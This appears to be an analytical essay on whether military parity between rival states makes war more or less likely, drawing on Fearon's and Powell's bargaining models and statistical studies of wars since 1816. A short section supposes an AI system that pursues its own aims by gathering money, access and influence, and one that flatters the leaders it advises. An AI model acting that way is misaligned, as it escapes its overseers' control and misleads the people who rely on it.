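# Does parity among power-seeking and manipulative actors stabilise international order?

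## What parity, stability and manipulation mean here

In international relations, parity is rough equality between rivals in some capability, usually military force. Its opposite is preponderance, in which one actor is much stronger than its rivals. Statesmen and scholars have argued for centuries over which leads to peace, and most have assumed that the rivals want power and will deceive one another to get it. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises new questions in this dispute because it may change how strong states are, how well they deceive, and perhaps who the rivals are.

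Writers on this subject have often used its terms loosely. "Balance of power", for example, can mean either a distribution of power in which no actor can dominate the rest or the theory that such a distribution keeps order. In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas complained of "philological, semantic, and theoretical confusion" in writing on the balance of power.

### Anarchy and relative power

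Political scientists call the world of states anarchic. *Anarchy Is What Explains the History of International Relations* (Wohlforth, 2019) defines anarchy as the lack of any higher authority that can enforce the agreements states make. The term does not imply chaos. A firm whose supplier breaks a contract can go to court, but when Germany broke its non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union by invading in June 1941, the Soviet Union had nobody to appeal to. Treaties between states therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the bargain for as long as it benefits from doing so. Theorists use the term "commitment problem" for cases where a deal would suit both sides but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

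Without an enforcer, what a state can get depends heavily on how strong it is compared with its neighbours. Wohlforth borrows an example from the historian E. H. Carr, the Locarno treaty, which guaranteed Germany's western frontier. How much each country wanted the guarantee changed with their relative strength, although the frontier stayed the same. When Germany first proposed such a treaty in December 1922, it was helpless, and France, which had nothing to fear from it, refused. Two years later each country feared the other about equally, and both welcomed the idea. Ten years after the treaty was concluded, Germany feared nothing from France, and the guarantee no longer had any value for Berlin.

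The political scientist John Mearsheimer draws a more drastic lesson. His theory, offensive realism, holds that great powers try to gain as much relative power as they can. *Sister Camilla and the Anarchic Schoolyard* (Mearsheimer, 2011) illustrates the theory with an anecdote from his childhood, which is not evidence but does show the difficulty. When a fierce nun supervised recess at his New York school, the bullies behaved. When she stayed indoors, a weak boy had no one to call. Mearsheimer daydreamed of fighting like the boxer Floyd Patterson. He insists that he had little wish to beat anyone up, and wanted to be the strongest boy in the yard because the strongest would be the safest. He supposes that most of the other boys had similar daydreams, but they could not all be the strongest. Theorists call it a security dilemma when the steps one party takes for its own safety make others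 less safe, and it can arise even without bullies.

Liberal scholars, who stress institutions, and constructivists, who stress shared ideas, dispute this bleak picture and argue that states can soften the effects of anarchy. Even among realists, the defensive school that follows Kenneth Waltz thinks most states want only enough power to be safe. This disagreement matters for parity because a state can live beside an equal if it wants only to be safe, but will regard that equal as an obstacle if it wants all the power it can get.

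### Three senses of stability

"Stability" has been even harder to define than "balance". Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multiple Power Systems and International Stability*, took it to mean that the system keeps its essential characteristics, no nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. In the same year Waltz defined it as durability together with peaceful adjustment. By 1979 he meant durability alone, and in 1993 he called his earlier mixing of the two an error. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, recounts this history in a footnote and abandons the word.

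The term "stability" is useful if its senses are kept distinct. It can mean the absence of major war (war between great powers), the survival of the actors as independent states, or the persistence of the distribution of power. The game theorists Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, similarly distinguished a stability in which no nation's existence is under threat from one in which no nation's resources are. In a later book, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) called the former "system stability" and refined the latter into "resource stability", under which the distribution of wealth and power can change only because some economies do better than others. Resource stability is weaker than persistence, since a country could fall from first place to fifth through slow growth alone and the system would still count as resource-stable.

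Europe before 1914 was stable in some senses but not in others. Between 1871 and 1914 its great powers all survived and did not fight one another on the continent. Yet the distribution of power was shifting as Germany and later Russia industrialised, and the historian Edward Mead Earle wrote of the years after 1890 that the world "moved crazily from one crisis to another and finally to catastrophe". The war that followed destroyed the Austro-Hungarian, Ottoman and Russian empires. Stability in the sense of peace means a low probability of war. A long peace is only indirect evidence of that, and Europe's forty-three years without a great-power war did not mean that the chance of one was low.

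The Cold War came apart along a different seam. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, Mearsheimer (2026) surveys great-power competition since 1800; by his count, as India's World summarises the article, the period up to 1945 produced nine great-power wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. The distribution also lasted, with two superpowers from 1945 to 1991. Then one of the two dissolved. The actor did not survive and the distribution did not persist, but no major war accompanied the collapse. (Smaller states would hardly call the period peaceful: the wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions.)

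In the 1990s the United States was the only great power. Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* in 1999 that this arrangement was both durable and peaceful. Monteiro answered that American forces had fought in Kuwait in 1991 and Kosovo in 1999, then in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the Cold War ended. Both can be right, since Monteiro grants that great-power war is impossible in a world with only one great power, which is true almost by definition. Survival was less secure for small states. Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and Kuwait regained its independence only because an American-led coalition fought for it. Scholars also disagree about whether the arrangement has persisted. Mearsheimer dates it from 1992 to 2016, about half as long as the Cold War, but others think it has not ended.

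Of the three senses of stability, the absence of major war is what most people have in mind when they ask whether equality is safe. From here on, "stability" without qualification means a low probability of major war.

### Parity in what?

Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Parity is how evenly matched those powers are. Two great powers may be unequal and five may be equal, so neither polarity nor parity can be inferred from the other. Mearsheimer describes the present world as multipolar, with the United States strongest, China a close second and Russia well behind. By that description, there are three great powers, but at most one pair, the United States and China, is near parity.

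Equality also depends on which capabilities are compared. Napoleonic France could threaten all of continental Europe but was much weaker than Britain at sea. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces in Eurasia, which, according to Monteiro, offset other kinds of American power. In both cases the rivals balanced each other even though they were unequal in nearly every individual capability.

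The point is clearer with nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on a threshold. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Extra warheads add little to deterrence between two states that both have this capability, and matching a rival's warhead count does not protect a state that lacks it. Monteiro classes North Korea with China and Russia as states able to deter any other, including the United States, although North Korea spends far less on its military by any measure. He also cites a 2006 argument that the United States had a chance of destroying Russia's nuclear forces in a first strike, even though the two arsenals were then similar in size.

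With AI it is harder still to say what to count. The technology is bipolar, according to Segal (2026), in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, but his figures give a different ratio for each yardstick:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's performance in the chip clusters that train and run AI models, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
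| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 |
| Researchers | attracts the most talented | trains close to half of the top tier |

None of these is a measure of military AI. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain an advantage from a technology more often by working it into training, doctrine and routine than by inventing it. If so, a state could match its rivals militarily with far less advanced AI models, or lead in models but be mediocre at using them.

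Parity in deceptive skill is also ambiguous, because deceiving and detecting deception are separate abilities. Two governments equally skilled at both might be excellent at detection, in which case little deception succeeds, or very poor at it, in which case each is regularly fooled. A state can also be good at deception without being strong, and a weak state often has more to hide than a strong one. Early on, Hitler explained in private that Germany must plead for peace "until we have become strong".

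The status quo distribution is how territory, influence and other benefits are currently divided. It is distinct from the distribution of power, so two rivals can be equally strong while one holds far more than the other. The peace of 1919 gave Germany and the Soviet Union terms that reflected their weakness at the time. Wohlforth attributes much of the turbulence of the next twenty years to both countries regaining power without a matching change in those terms.

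### Power-seeking and manipulation

A power-seeking actor tries to increase its control over others. This definition leaves out motive because actors with different motives can look alike to others. The boy in the schoolyard wants strength for safety, while a conqueror may want it for its own sake. A state with boundless aims also has good reason to pretend that its grievances are modest. In the 1930s, foreign governments heard Hitler express both a wish for limited revisions to an unfair treaty and an ambition to control Europe, and they had no sure way of telling which was his real aim.

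Manipulation is changing what others believe or choose by means that bypass or mislead their judgement. It includes deception, but it does not require a false statement, since a stream of true stories selected to frighten people can also manipulate them. Suppose a government wants its neighbour to hand over a border province. It uses persuasion if it publishes an honest survey showing that the inhabitants wish to leave and lets the neighbour check the figures. It makes an open threat if it masses troops, announces that it will invade, and means it. The threat is brutal, but the neighbour sees its situation accurately and can weigh its options. The government manipulates its neighbour if it instead forges the survey, pays the neighbour's newspapers to print it, and plays on the prime minister's known dread of civil unrest until he stops asking for evidence.

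Bluffing falls between the threat and the forgery. In a bluff, the government masses the same troops but does not intend to use them. This is strictly a form of manipulation, since it misleads, but a narrow and familiar one. A bluff concerns the bluffer's own strength or resolve, which theorists call private information because the rival cannot observe it directly. The rival knows that bluffs happen and discounts the threat accordingly. It may wait for a costly signal, a message or act that a bluffer would lose too much by copying. The forged survey is harder to guard against, because the neighbour may not know there is anything to discount.

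### AI as tool, adviser and actor

Most discussion of AI and the balance of power treats AI as a tool that governments use to find targets, break into networks or write propaganda. On this view, the rivals are still states, and parity in AI works much like parity in aircraft, with the measurement problems already described.

An AI system can also advise. If a leader relies on one to interpret a rival's troop movements, the leader's view of the rival depends partly on that system. The system can do harm even if it has no aims of its own. Two states of equal strength may badly misjudge each other if the system flatters its user or errs in a consistent direction, or if the rival's intelligence service feeds it false material.

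The remaining possibility is an AI system that is itself an actor, pursuing aims that no government gave it and gathering money, access or influence to do so. Any comparison of strength would then have to include the system as well as the states. Private companies are a more immediate example of a new actor. Segal warns that if the leading AI laboratories built a system that surpassed people in every field, they could launch cyberattacks, wield political influence or design new weapons to seize power. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

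The nuclear and AI balances are both unsettled in late 2026. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February with no successor. Perry World House describes the United States, Russia and China as nuclear "peers" (it puts the word in quotation marks, and their arsenals differ in size), and says nuclear-armed states are putting their effort into deterrence and little into cooperation. The United States and China lead in AI. Private money dominates in the United States, where Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and private investment at more than $109 billion in 2024. The leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do, and Segal thinks a dramatic breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. Anyone judging the balance from outside the laboratories, including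 foreign governments, may be relying on out-of-date information.

### Two intuitions about equals

People tend to start from one of two intuitions about evenly matched rivals. The first is that they restrain each other. Neither can expect an easy victory, so neither starts a war, and small states survive between them. The historian A. J. P. Taylor credited the balance of power with Europe's periods of peace between 1848 and 1914, because no state was ever "strong enough to eat up all the rest".

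Winston Churchill, speaking about the Soviet Union in 1946, called the old doctrine of a balance of power unsound. He argued that the Western democracies should not work on "narrow margins, offering temptations to a trial of strength", and he wanted a superiority so large that nobody would be tempted to test it. On this view, equality is dangerous because each side can imagine winning, whereas a state facing a far stronger rival knows it would lose and gives way.

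The same disagreement arises over deception. Well-matched deceivers might see through each other and stop trying, or each might believe it had fooled the other. Taylor and Churchill both described a contest with nearly even odds, but they differed over whether a government facing such odds prefers a settlement to the gamble.

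## How equal power affects bargaining between two rivals

A government with even odds of winning a war may settle or risk fighting, depending partly on what its rival offers. That offer depends on how strong each side is. Scholars of military parity were long divided into two schools, each arguing from one of these facts.

### The balance-of-power and preponderance schools

The balance-of-power school holds that states want more power, as Hans Morgenthau argued in *Politics among Nations*, and that under anarchy only the power of other states can stop them from taking it. On this view, a state keeps its demands modest when its neighbour is strong enough to inflict heavy losses in any war. Without an equal, it lacks that reason for restraint, however good its present intentions. Arnold Wolfers, whom Powell (1996) quotes in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, thought peace would last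 better under a balance that restrained every nation than under the dominance of a few, even if people considered those few peace-loving. Some versions of the argument require enough states to form coalitions against an aggressor, but Quincy Wright applied it to just two. He expected great instability between them unless they were "very nearly equal in power" or had frontiers that were far apart or hard to cross.

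The preponderance school starts from the fact that a war needs two willing sides. A. F. K. Organski reasoned that a much stronger state can get what it wants without fighting, and that its weak rival would be "plainly foolish to attempt battle". War therefore requires the weaker side to think it has a chance, and it is more likely to think so when the two are nearly equal.

Blainey (2007), in *The Causes of War* (first published in 1973), came to a similar conclusion by looking at what governments believe. He compares diplomats to traders in a bazaar that has no agreed currency. Each sets a price based on his estimate of his country's strength. They can make a deal if their estimates agree. But if each thinks his own side is stronger, each asks for more than the other will give, and the same confidence makes war look attractive. Blainey calls war "a dispute about the measurement of power",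 and there is less to dispute when one side is clearly stronger.

Blainey takes his evidence from the ends of wars, the rare times when he thinks governments can measure power accurately. The War of the Austrian Succession ended in 1748 with a treaty that mainly confirmed the status quo, and another general war began eight years later. The Peace of Amiens of 1802, with France dominant on the continent and Britain at sea, lasted little more than a year. By contrast, the wars that ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945 had undisputed winners, and he finds that Europe's most marked periods of peace began while the losers were at their weakest.

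The peace after 1918 was not especially long. More importantly, a decisive victory shows who is stronger and also lets the winner rewrite the treaties so that the division of territory matches the division of power. The peace that follows may result as much from this match as from the winner's superior power, and it is hard to separate the two effects by studying the ends of wars.

Powell pointed out that each school had described only one side of the bargain. Suppose that A grows stronger and B weaker. B will now accept demands it would once have fought over, as Organski said. But A knows this and demands more, as Wolfers feared. B might give up one province without a fight, but A may now want two. B's willingness to concede more makes war less likely, while A's larger demands make it more likely, and verbal argument is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

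The effect of equal power on the risk of war can depend on whether states adjust their demands to their strength. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman analysed a model in which domestic politics fixes each state's demands in advance, so a stronger state cannot ask for more. Powell reports that war is least likely in this model when power is uneven, as Organski concluded. But governments usually adjust their demands to what they think they can get.

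### The bargaining range

Comparing the two effects requires knowing which settlements each side would prefer to war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account. States A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both measured relative to how much that state values the territory. The same casualties therefore count for less with a government that wants the land badly.

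A's expected value for war is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, or p − cA. B's is 1 − p − cB. Suppose a settlement gives A the share x and B the rest. A prefers the settlement if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war for any x between p − cA and p + cB. Theorists call this interval the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, which does not depend on p.

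Let fighting cost each side 0.1. If the two are equal in military strength, p is 0.5, each expects 0.4 from a war, and both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. If A is much stronger and p is 0.9, A expects 0.8 from a war and B expects nothing. The range then runs from 0.8 to 1. It has moved in A's favour, but it is still 0.2 wide. (If A were stronger still, the formula would put the top of the range above 1, but A cannot take more than everything. By that point B would rather give up the whole territory than fight.)

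Equal strength therefore neither creates nor removes room for a deal. It only changes which deals are acceptable.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability of victory, even if neither government knows it. Second, the states do not prefer an even chance of getting everything to a certain half. Fearon thinks this is true of most leaders, though Hitler may have been an exception. Third, the states can divide whatever they are disputing.

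The last assumption, that rivals can divide what they are fighting over, looks the weakest. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided. But states can often get a concession by offering money or a concession elsewhere, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. In principle, rivals could even draw lots for a throne, with odds that reflected their strength, and avoid the losses of a war. The loser might then go to war anyway, however, and Powell (2006) concluded that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.

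### Why rivals miss a deal that both would prefer

If some settlement is always better for both sides than war, then ambition and hostility are not enough to explain why rational governments fight, because even a greedy government would rather make its gains without casualties. Fearon argues that when such governments do fight, either private information has kept them from finding a settlement or a commitment problem has kept them from relying on one.

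Private information can keep rivals from finding the bargaining range. If each of the equal rivals in the earlier example, with costs of 0.1 each, believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.6 from a war, and no division of the territory gives both that much. They could in principle compare their evidence and agree on the odds, but a state has reasons to exaggerate its strength, and sometimes to hide it, so neither can trust what the other says.

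In 1904, Russian leaders, like most European observers, felt almost certain that Russia would win a war with Japan. Japan's chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese had far better intelligence about Russian forces in north-east Asia, and they knew how much their own army had improved. Fearon thinks they might have avoided the war if they could have convinced the Tsar of their chances. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining in detail how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. Russia kept refusing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria until Japan attacked.

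Fearon suggests that rivals may disagree about their odds of victory more because complicated military questions are hard to judge than because information is hidden. If hidden information were the whole cause, a government that met unexpected firmness in a crisis ought to conclude that its rival was stronger than it had thought. Fearon knew of no clear instance in which leaders had reasoned this way about the odds of victory, though they often revised their view of a rival's resolve.

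A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce. Armies are in the same position if a surprise attack gives a large enough advantage. Suppose that two equally strong states each win 65 per cent of the time if they attack first, and that fighting again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Each can then expect 0.55 from striking first, so each would need at least 0.55 of the territory to keep the peace, which is impossible because their shares add up to only 1.

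A concession can also change the balance of power that led to it. In 1939 Stalin demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that both governments wanted to avoid. The same problem arises when one side is expected to grow stronger, even if no land changes hands.

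If parity in military strength affects the chance of war, it must do so by making one of these obstacles larger or smaller.

### Powell's model of offers and attacks

Powell studied private information about the costs of war. In his model, state A holds a share q of the territory and state B holds 1 − q. One state proposes a new division, and the other can accept, attack or make a counteroffer. Accepting or attacking ends the bargaining. Otherwise, offers can continue indefinitely, and each state enjoys its original share in the meantime. If either state attacks, A wins all the territory with probability p. Both states know p, and p = 0.5 represents military parity.

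Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it expects more from war than it has under the status quo. A is dissatisfied if p − cA is greater than q, and B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − cB is greater than 1 − q. Both conditions cannot hold at once, because adding them would make 1 − cA − cB greater than 1, which is impossible if fighting does any damage. At most one rival therefore wants to overturn the status quo by force.

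Suppose A and B are equally strong, but A holds 0.8 of the territory and B holds 0.2. B can expect 0.5 from a war, minus its cost of fighting. If A knew that this cost was 0.1, it would raise B's share to 0.4, and B would accept. With full information, the satisfied state always concedes enough to prevent war, whatever the distribution of power.

Now suppose each state knows its own cost of fighting but not the other's. A knows only that B's cost lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Haggling will not reveal B's cost. A never concedes more than it would take to satisfy the toughest opponent it might still be facing, so a B that is willing to fight gains nothing by prolonging a status quo it dislikes, and either accepts A's offer or attacks. If B instead refuses and only asks for more, A can infer that B is unwilling to fight, so A concedes nothing. The outcome therefore depends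 on A's opening offer.

Let A offer B a share y, somewhere between the 0.2 that B has and 0.5. B attacks if 0.5 − cB is greater than y, and the chance of that is 0.5 − y. A's expected payoff is

(0.5 − y)(0.5 − cA) + (0.5 + y)(1 − y).

The first term covers war and the second covers a settlement. The payoff is highest at y = cA/2. If A's cost of fighting is 0.6, it offers B a share of 0.3 and accepts a 20 per cent risk of war. If A's cost is below 0.4, the formula gives B less than it already holds, so A keeps the status quo and the risk is 30 per cent. An outsider knows as little about A's cost as A knows about B's, so the overall risk is an average over all the costs A might have. A makes no concession in 40 per cent of cases, where the risk is 30 per cent, and concedes something in the other 60 per cent, where the risk averages 15 per cent. The overall risk is therefore 0.12 + 0.09, or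 21 per cent.

For any p and q, if both states' costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of war is

|p − q| − |p − q|²

so long as the gap between p and q is no more than 1/2. Beyond that it stays at 1/4. The table gives the probability of war for two divisions of the territory and three distributions of power.

| A's share under the status quo | B much stronger (p = 0.2) | Equal strength (p = 0.5) | A much stronger (p = 0.8) |
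|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| q = 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |

If the territory is evenly divided, war is least likely when the two states are equally strong, as the balance-of-power school argues. If A holds four-fifths of the territory, the risk of war is 21 per cent when the two are equally strong and zero when A is much stronger. This gives the preponderance school little support, because the risk is highest when the preponderant state is B, which holds only a fifth. In this model, parity in military strength is safe only if the rivals also share the benefits equally.

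The percentages depend on the range of costs that Powell chose and are not forecasts. The finding that war is least likely when power matches benefits is much more robust, because it holds whatever the two sides believe about each other's costs, provided they agree on p and neither is risk-seeking. The match does not have to be perfect. If both governments know that fighting will cost each of them at least 0.3, an 80–20 division between equally strong sides is safe, because even a B with the lowest possible costs would expect no more from war than the 0.2 it already has.

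The idea goes back to Robert Gilpin's account of great wars, in which a dominant state imposes its terms after winning and those terms outlast its dominance. It also fits Wohlforth's explanation of the turbulence between the world wars.

A later model, in *A Theory of Power Wars* (Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari 2020), reaches a similar result. It separates military power, which decides who wins a war, from political power, which decides who gets what in peacetime. In the simplest version, institutions fix the peacetime shares, so the rivals cannot bargain over them, and both know what a war would cost. If one side's share is smaller than what its military strength would win it on average, it attacks whenever the shortfall exceeds the cost of war. If that cost is again equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of war equals the shortfall, which is 0.3 when the armies are equal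 and the division is 80–20. Powell's figure for the same case is 0.21, because his satisfied state sometimes makes concessions. When the two sides can bargain over two periods, war can still break out in the first, because neither side can commit in advance to how it would use any power it gained from an indecisive war.

### Fearon's contrary result

Powell reports that a 1992 conference paper by Fearon found the probability of war "completely insensitive" to the distribution of power. Fearon's 1995 article includes a model of this kind. In it, one rival, A, seizes whatever share x it likes instead of proposing a new division. The other, B, must either accept the seizure or go to war to reverse it.

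B fights if its cost is less than x − p, so what matters is how far A's share exceeds its chance of winning. Call that excess m. If B's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of war is also m, and A's expected payoff is

m(p − cA) + (1 − m)(p + m) = p + m(1 − cA) − m².

A's strength, p, is only an added term in its expected payoff, so it doesn't affect the best choice of m, which is (1 − cA)/2. If A's cost is 0.6, m is 0.2. A then demands half the territory when p is 0.3 and nine-tenths when p is 0.7, but the risk of war is 20 per cent in both cases. Powell's two effects cancel exactly here, because as A grows stronger relative to B, the extra territory it demands equals the extra territory B is willing to concede.

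The cancellation stops when A has nothing more to demand. If p is 0.9, A would like to take 1.1 but must stop at 1, and the risk falls to 10 per cent. Organski's claim is therefore true of extreme preponderance in this model, because the stronger state is already demanding everything. The cancellation also requires B to lose exactly as much from a shift in power as A gains, which may not be true if the states are averse to risk.

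The two models disagree mainly because Fearon's calculation does not include the status quo share q. Once A has moved its troops in, the old division no longer exists, and B can only compare the new one with war. In Powell's model, neither state can change the division without the other's consent or a war, so the satisfied state can keep what it has, and it does so if the gap between p and q is small. When the gap is larger than 1/2, the satisfied state always makes a concession, which grows exactly as fast as its rival's strength, so the risk stays at 1/4 through the same cancellation as in Fearon's model. A dispute over a treaty that both sides must sign resembles Powell's model, while the sudden occupation of an undefended island resembles Fearon's. Equal strength is reassuring only in the treaty case, and only if the existing division is equal too.

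### When the rivals do not know the odds

Powell's model has only two states, so no third party can join the weaker one. Their relative strength does not change through growth or transfers of territory, and neither gains by attacking first. The model also excludes risk-seeking states. These are serious restrictions, but the assumption that both sides know p matters most to the argument between the two schools, because Blainey's whole case is that they do not know it.

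Powell, following Fearon, treats the model as a counterexample to Blainey because the two states may fight even though they agree about their relative strength. Disagreement about power is therefore not necessary for war, but it can destroy a peace that would hold in the model. Suppose two equally strong states each hold half of a territory worth 1, fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 0.1, and each overrates its own chance of winning by 0.15. Each then expects 0.55 from war, more than the 0.5 it already has, so both prefer to fight.

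The same mistake is just as dangerous between unequal states. If A's true chance of winning is 0.8 and it holds 0.8 of the territory, the same overconfidence leads A to expect 0.85 from a war and B to expect 0.25, so again both want more than they have. Blainey's argument counts against parity in particular only if governments make bigger mistakes when they are evenly matched.

Using a take-it-or-leave-it bargaining model and data on conflicts, Reed (2003) concludes in *Information, Power, and War* that states know least about each other near parity, and that this makes armed conflict more likely. This is plausible because hidden facts about morale or training may decide a war between equals but will rarely change the result when one army is ten times the size of the other. However, governments do not always know that they are evenly matched. In 1904 most European observers thought Russia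 was much stronger than Japan, and Russia refused to compromise because it believed the same.

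## What the record of past wars shows about equal power

Bargaining models show how equal strength could raise or lower the risk of war, but not which has happened more often. Since the early 1970s political scientists have tried to find out by counting the wars of the past two centuries, but their answers conflict, partly because they counted different things.

### Counting wars and measuring strength

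Most studies follow pairs of states year by year, so France and Germany in 1900 and in 1901 count as two observations. For each observation, the researcher records how evenly matched the two states were and whether a war began between them. Wars are rare, so many researchers also count militarised disputes, in which states threaten, display or use force short of war.

The usual measure of national strength is the Composite Index of National Capability. As Williams explains in *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, the index averages a country's shares of six world totals: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. A country with shares of 12, 8, 14, 12, 6 and 8 per cent, in that order, scores 10 per cent. If its rival scores 5 per cent, the capability ratio is 2 to 1.

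The 1866 war between Prussia and Austria shows what such a ratio can miss. Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, gives yearly scores for both countries from a similar index. In 1860 Prussia scored 6.4 and Austria 9.8, so Prussia had about 65 per cent of Austria's strength. By 1865 the scores were 8.9 and 9.4, or 95 per cent. War followed a year later, but the two had been just as close in 1861, at 7.5 and 7.9, and had not fought. Prussia, with Italy as its ally, beat Austria in seven weeks, although the index had put Prussia slightly behind.

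The index does not measure generalship, morale or diplomacy. Researchers have proposed other measures, including one by Carroll and Kenkel that uses machine learning to estimate from the index's six components which of two countries would win a fight, which is closer to the probability of victory in the bargaining models. Williams has compared many of these measures and finds them strongly correlated, so switching measures is unlikely to change a result much, though they may all miss the same factors.

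### Pairs of states

Two equally powerful small countries on opposite sides of the world will almost certainly never fight, and a great power and a tiny, distant state probably won't either. A study of every pair of states in the world therefore includes a huge number of peaceful observations that reveal little about parity. Distance matters a great deal. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, cites a count in which 59 of the 67 interstate wars since 1815 were between states that shared a border or were separated by less than 150 miles of water.

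One remedy is to study only neighbours. Weede (1976) did so in *Overwhelming Preponderance as a Pacifying Condition Among Contiguous Asian Dyads, 1950–1969* and concluded that preponderance substantially reduces the risk of war only when it is overwhelming, at about ten to one. If that is right, a state with twice its neighbour's strength gets little of the safety that the preponderance school predicts. Weede's sample covers one continent for twenty years, but a much broader study had a similar result. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) compared seven suspected causes of war across all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Pairs in which neither state was overwhelmingly stronger were more prone to war, but this condition ranked only fifth of the six that mattered. Sharing a border ranked first.

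Williams's own analysis of armed confrontations from 1816 to 2014 shows the size of the effect more clearly. Williams estimates which country in a pair starts a confrontation, allowing for distance, great-power status and the time since the two last clashed. Each unit of the natural logarithm of the capability ratio adds 0.0843 to the log-odds that a country will start one. The odds for a country ten times as strong as its counterpart are therefore about 1.21 times those for a country facing an equal. By comparison, being neighbours multiplies the odds by about 23.

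The finding that stronger states start more fights seems to favour the balance-of-power school. But when Williams used the same data to test only whether a confrontation broke out, regardless of who started it, unequal pairs of states fought less, as the preponderance school expects. Williams presents the two findings as contradictory and admits to not knowing why they differ.

Both findings can be true. Suppose two equal neighbours each start three fights in a century. If one became far stronger, it might start two and its intimidated rival none. The pair would fight less often, and the stronger state would start every fight. The first analysis could hardly detect this fall in the total, because its equation raises the stronger state's odds by about as much as it lowers the weaker one's. In both versions, the predicted effect of the power ratio on the chance of conflict is too small to matter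 in practice.

Even if unequal pairs of states fight less, a state that builds up its forces to outmatch an equal may not make itself safer. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, compares conflict to gravity, which is strongest between large bodies that are close together. Large, powerful countries have more means and more reasons to fight, and Hegre finds that size and distance are more strongly related to conflict than any other factor in studies of pairs. Most studies do not properly account for size. When one of two equals doubles its power, the overall risk of conflict rises, because the risk that comes with its greater size outweighs the reduction that comes with inequality. A state that became stronger than its rival only because the rival declined would not face this added risk.

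Parity might also be a by-product of something else that causes war. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, traces the link between relative strength and conflict to how, when and where states form. They tend to form in regional clusters, and their capabilities change little afterwards. Serbia and Bulgaria, for example, both emerged from the Ottoman Empire's retreat in 1878 as small, poor states in a region of unsettled borders, and they fought in 1885. They were roughly equal because they formed at the same time, and the Ottoman retreat may also have left the borders unsettled. If many equal pairs in the data are like this one, making two established states equal would not necessarily make them more likely to fight.

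Two later studies question relying on the power ratio alone. Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, objects that researchers treat all balanced pairs as alike, though two major powers and two minor states can have the same ratio. Crisher argues that uncertainty about the costs of fighting is what matters within such pairs. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) criticises the neglect of the "loss-of-strength gradient", the tendency of a state's power to weaken with distance from home. Suppose a state has an index score of 10 and its distant rival has 6. If the first state loses a third of its strength on the way, it arrives with 6.7, and the two are near parity on the battlefield. *Power, Parity, and Place* finds that half a century of such studies has produced no consensus on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off a dispute.

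### Wars between great powers

Comparing great powers avoids much of the trouble with distant and tiny states, because great powers can usually reach one another and have plenty to quarrel over. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler compared leading powers with their challengers in periods of about twenty years between 1860 and 1975, using national product to measure strength. They found no war in the four cases where the two were unequal, or in the six where they were equal but neither was overtaking the other. War broke out in five of the ten cases where the challenger was equal and overtaking. On these figures, parity was dangerous only when the challenger was also overtaking the leading power.

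Moul (1985) argues that European great powers tended to fight as they approached equality, unless geography kept them apart. In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989* (2003), he extends the period and finds very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers already in a dispute. He thinks earlier work obscured this by ignoring alliances, geography and the political weakness of some governments, and by treating pairs of states in isolation.

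Correcting for all this requires judgement. To compare the two sides in the Crimean War, Moul allowed for the distance from Portsmouth and Marseille to the Crimea. His ratio of 1.22 depended on an assumed loss of strength for each day of transport, and he called it arbitrary but reasonable. It also left out Russia's great difficulty in moving troops across its empire.

Studying only states in a dispute can also give a different answer from studying all pairs. If 20 of 100 equal pairs have a dispute and 4 go to war, while 5 of 100 unequal pairs have a dispute and 1 goes to war, the equal pairs fight four times as many wars, even though one dispute in five escalates in both groups. Weak states that enter disputes with strong ones are also unusual. They may have a powerful ally or care intensely about the issue, whereas most weak states have neither advantage and give way before anyone records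 a dispute. Moul's finding is about which disputes become wars, so it doesn't show how often equals get into disputes.

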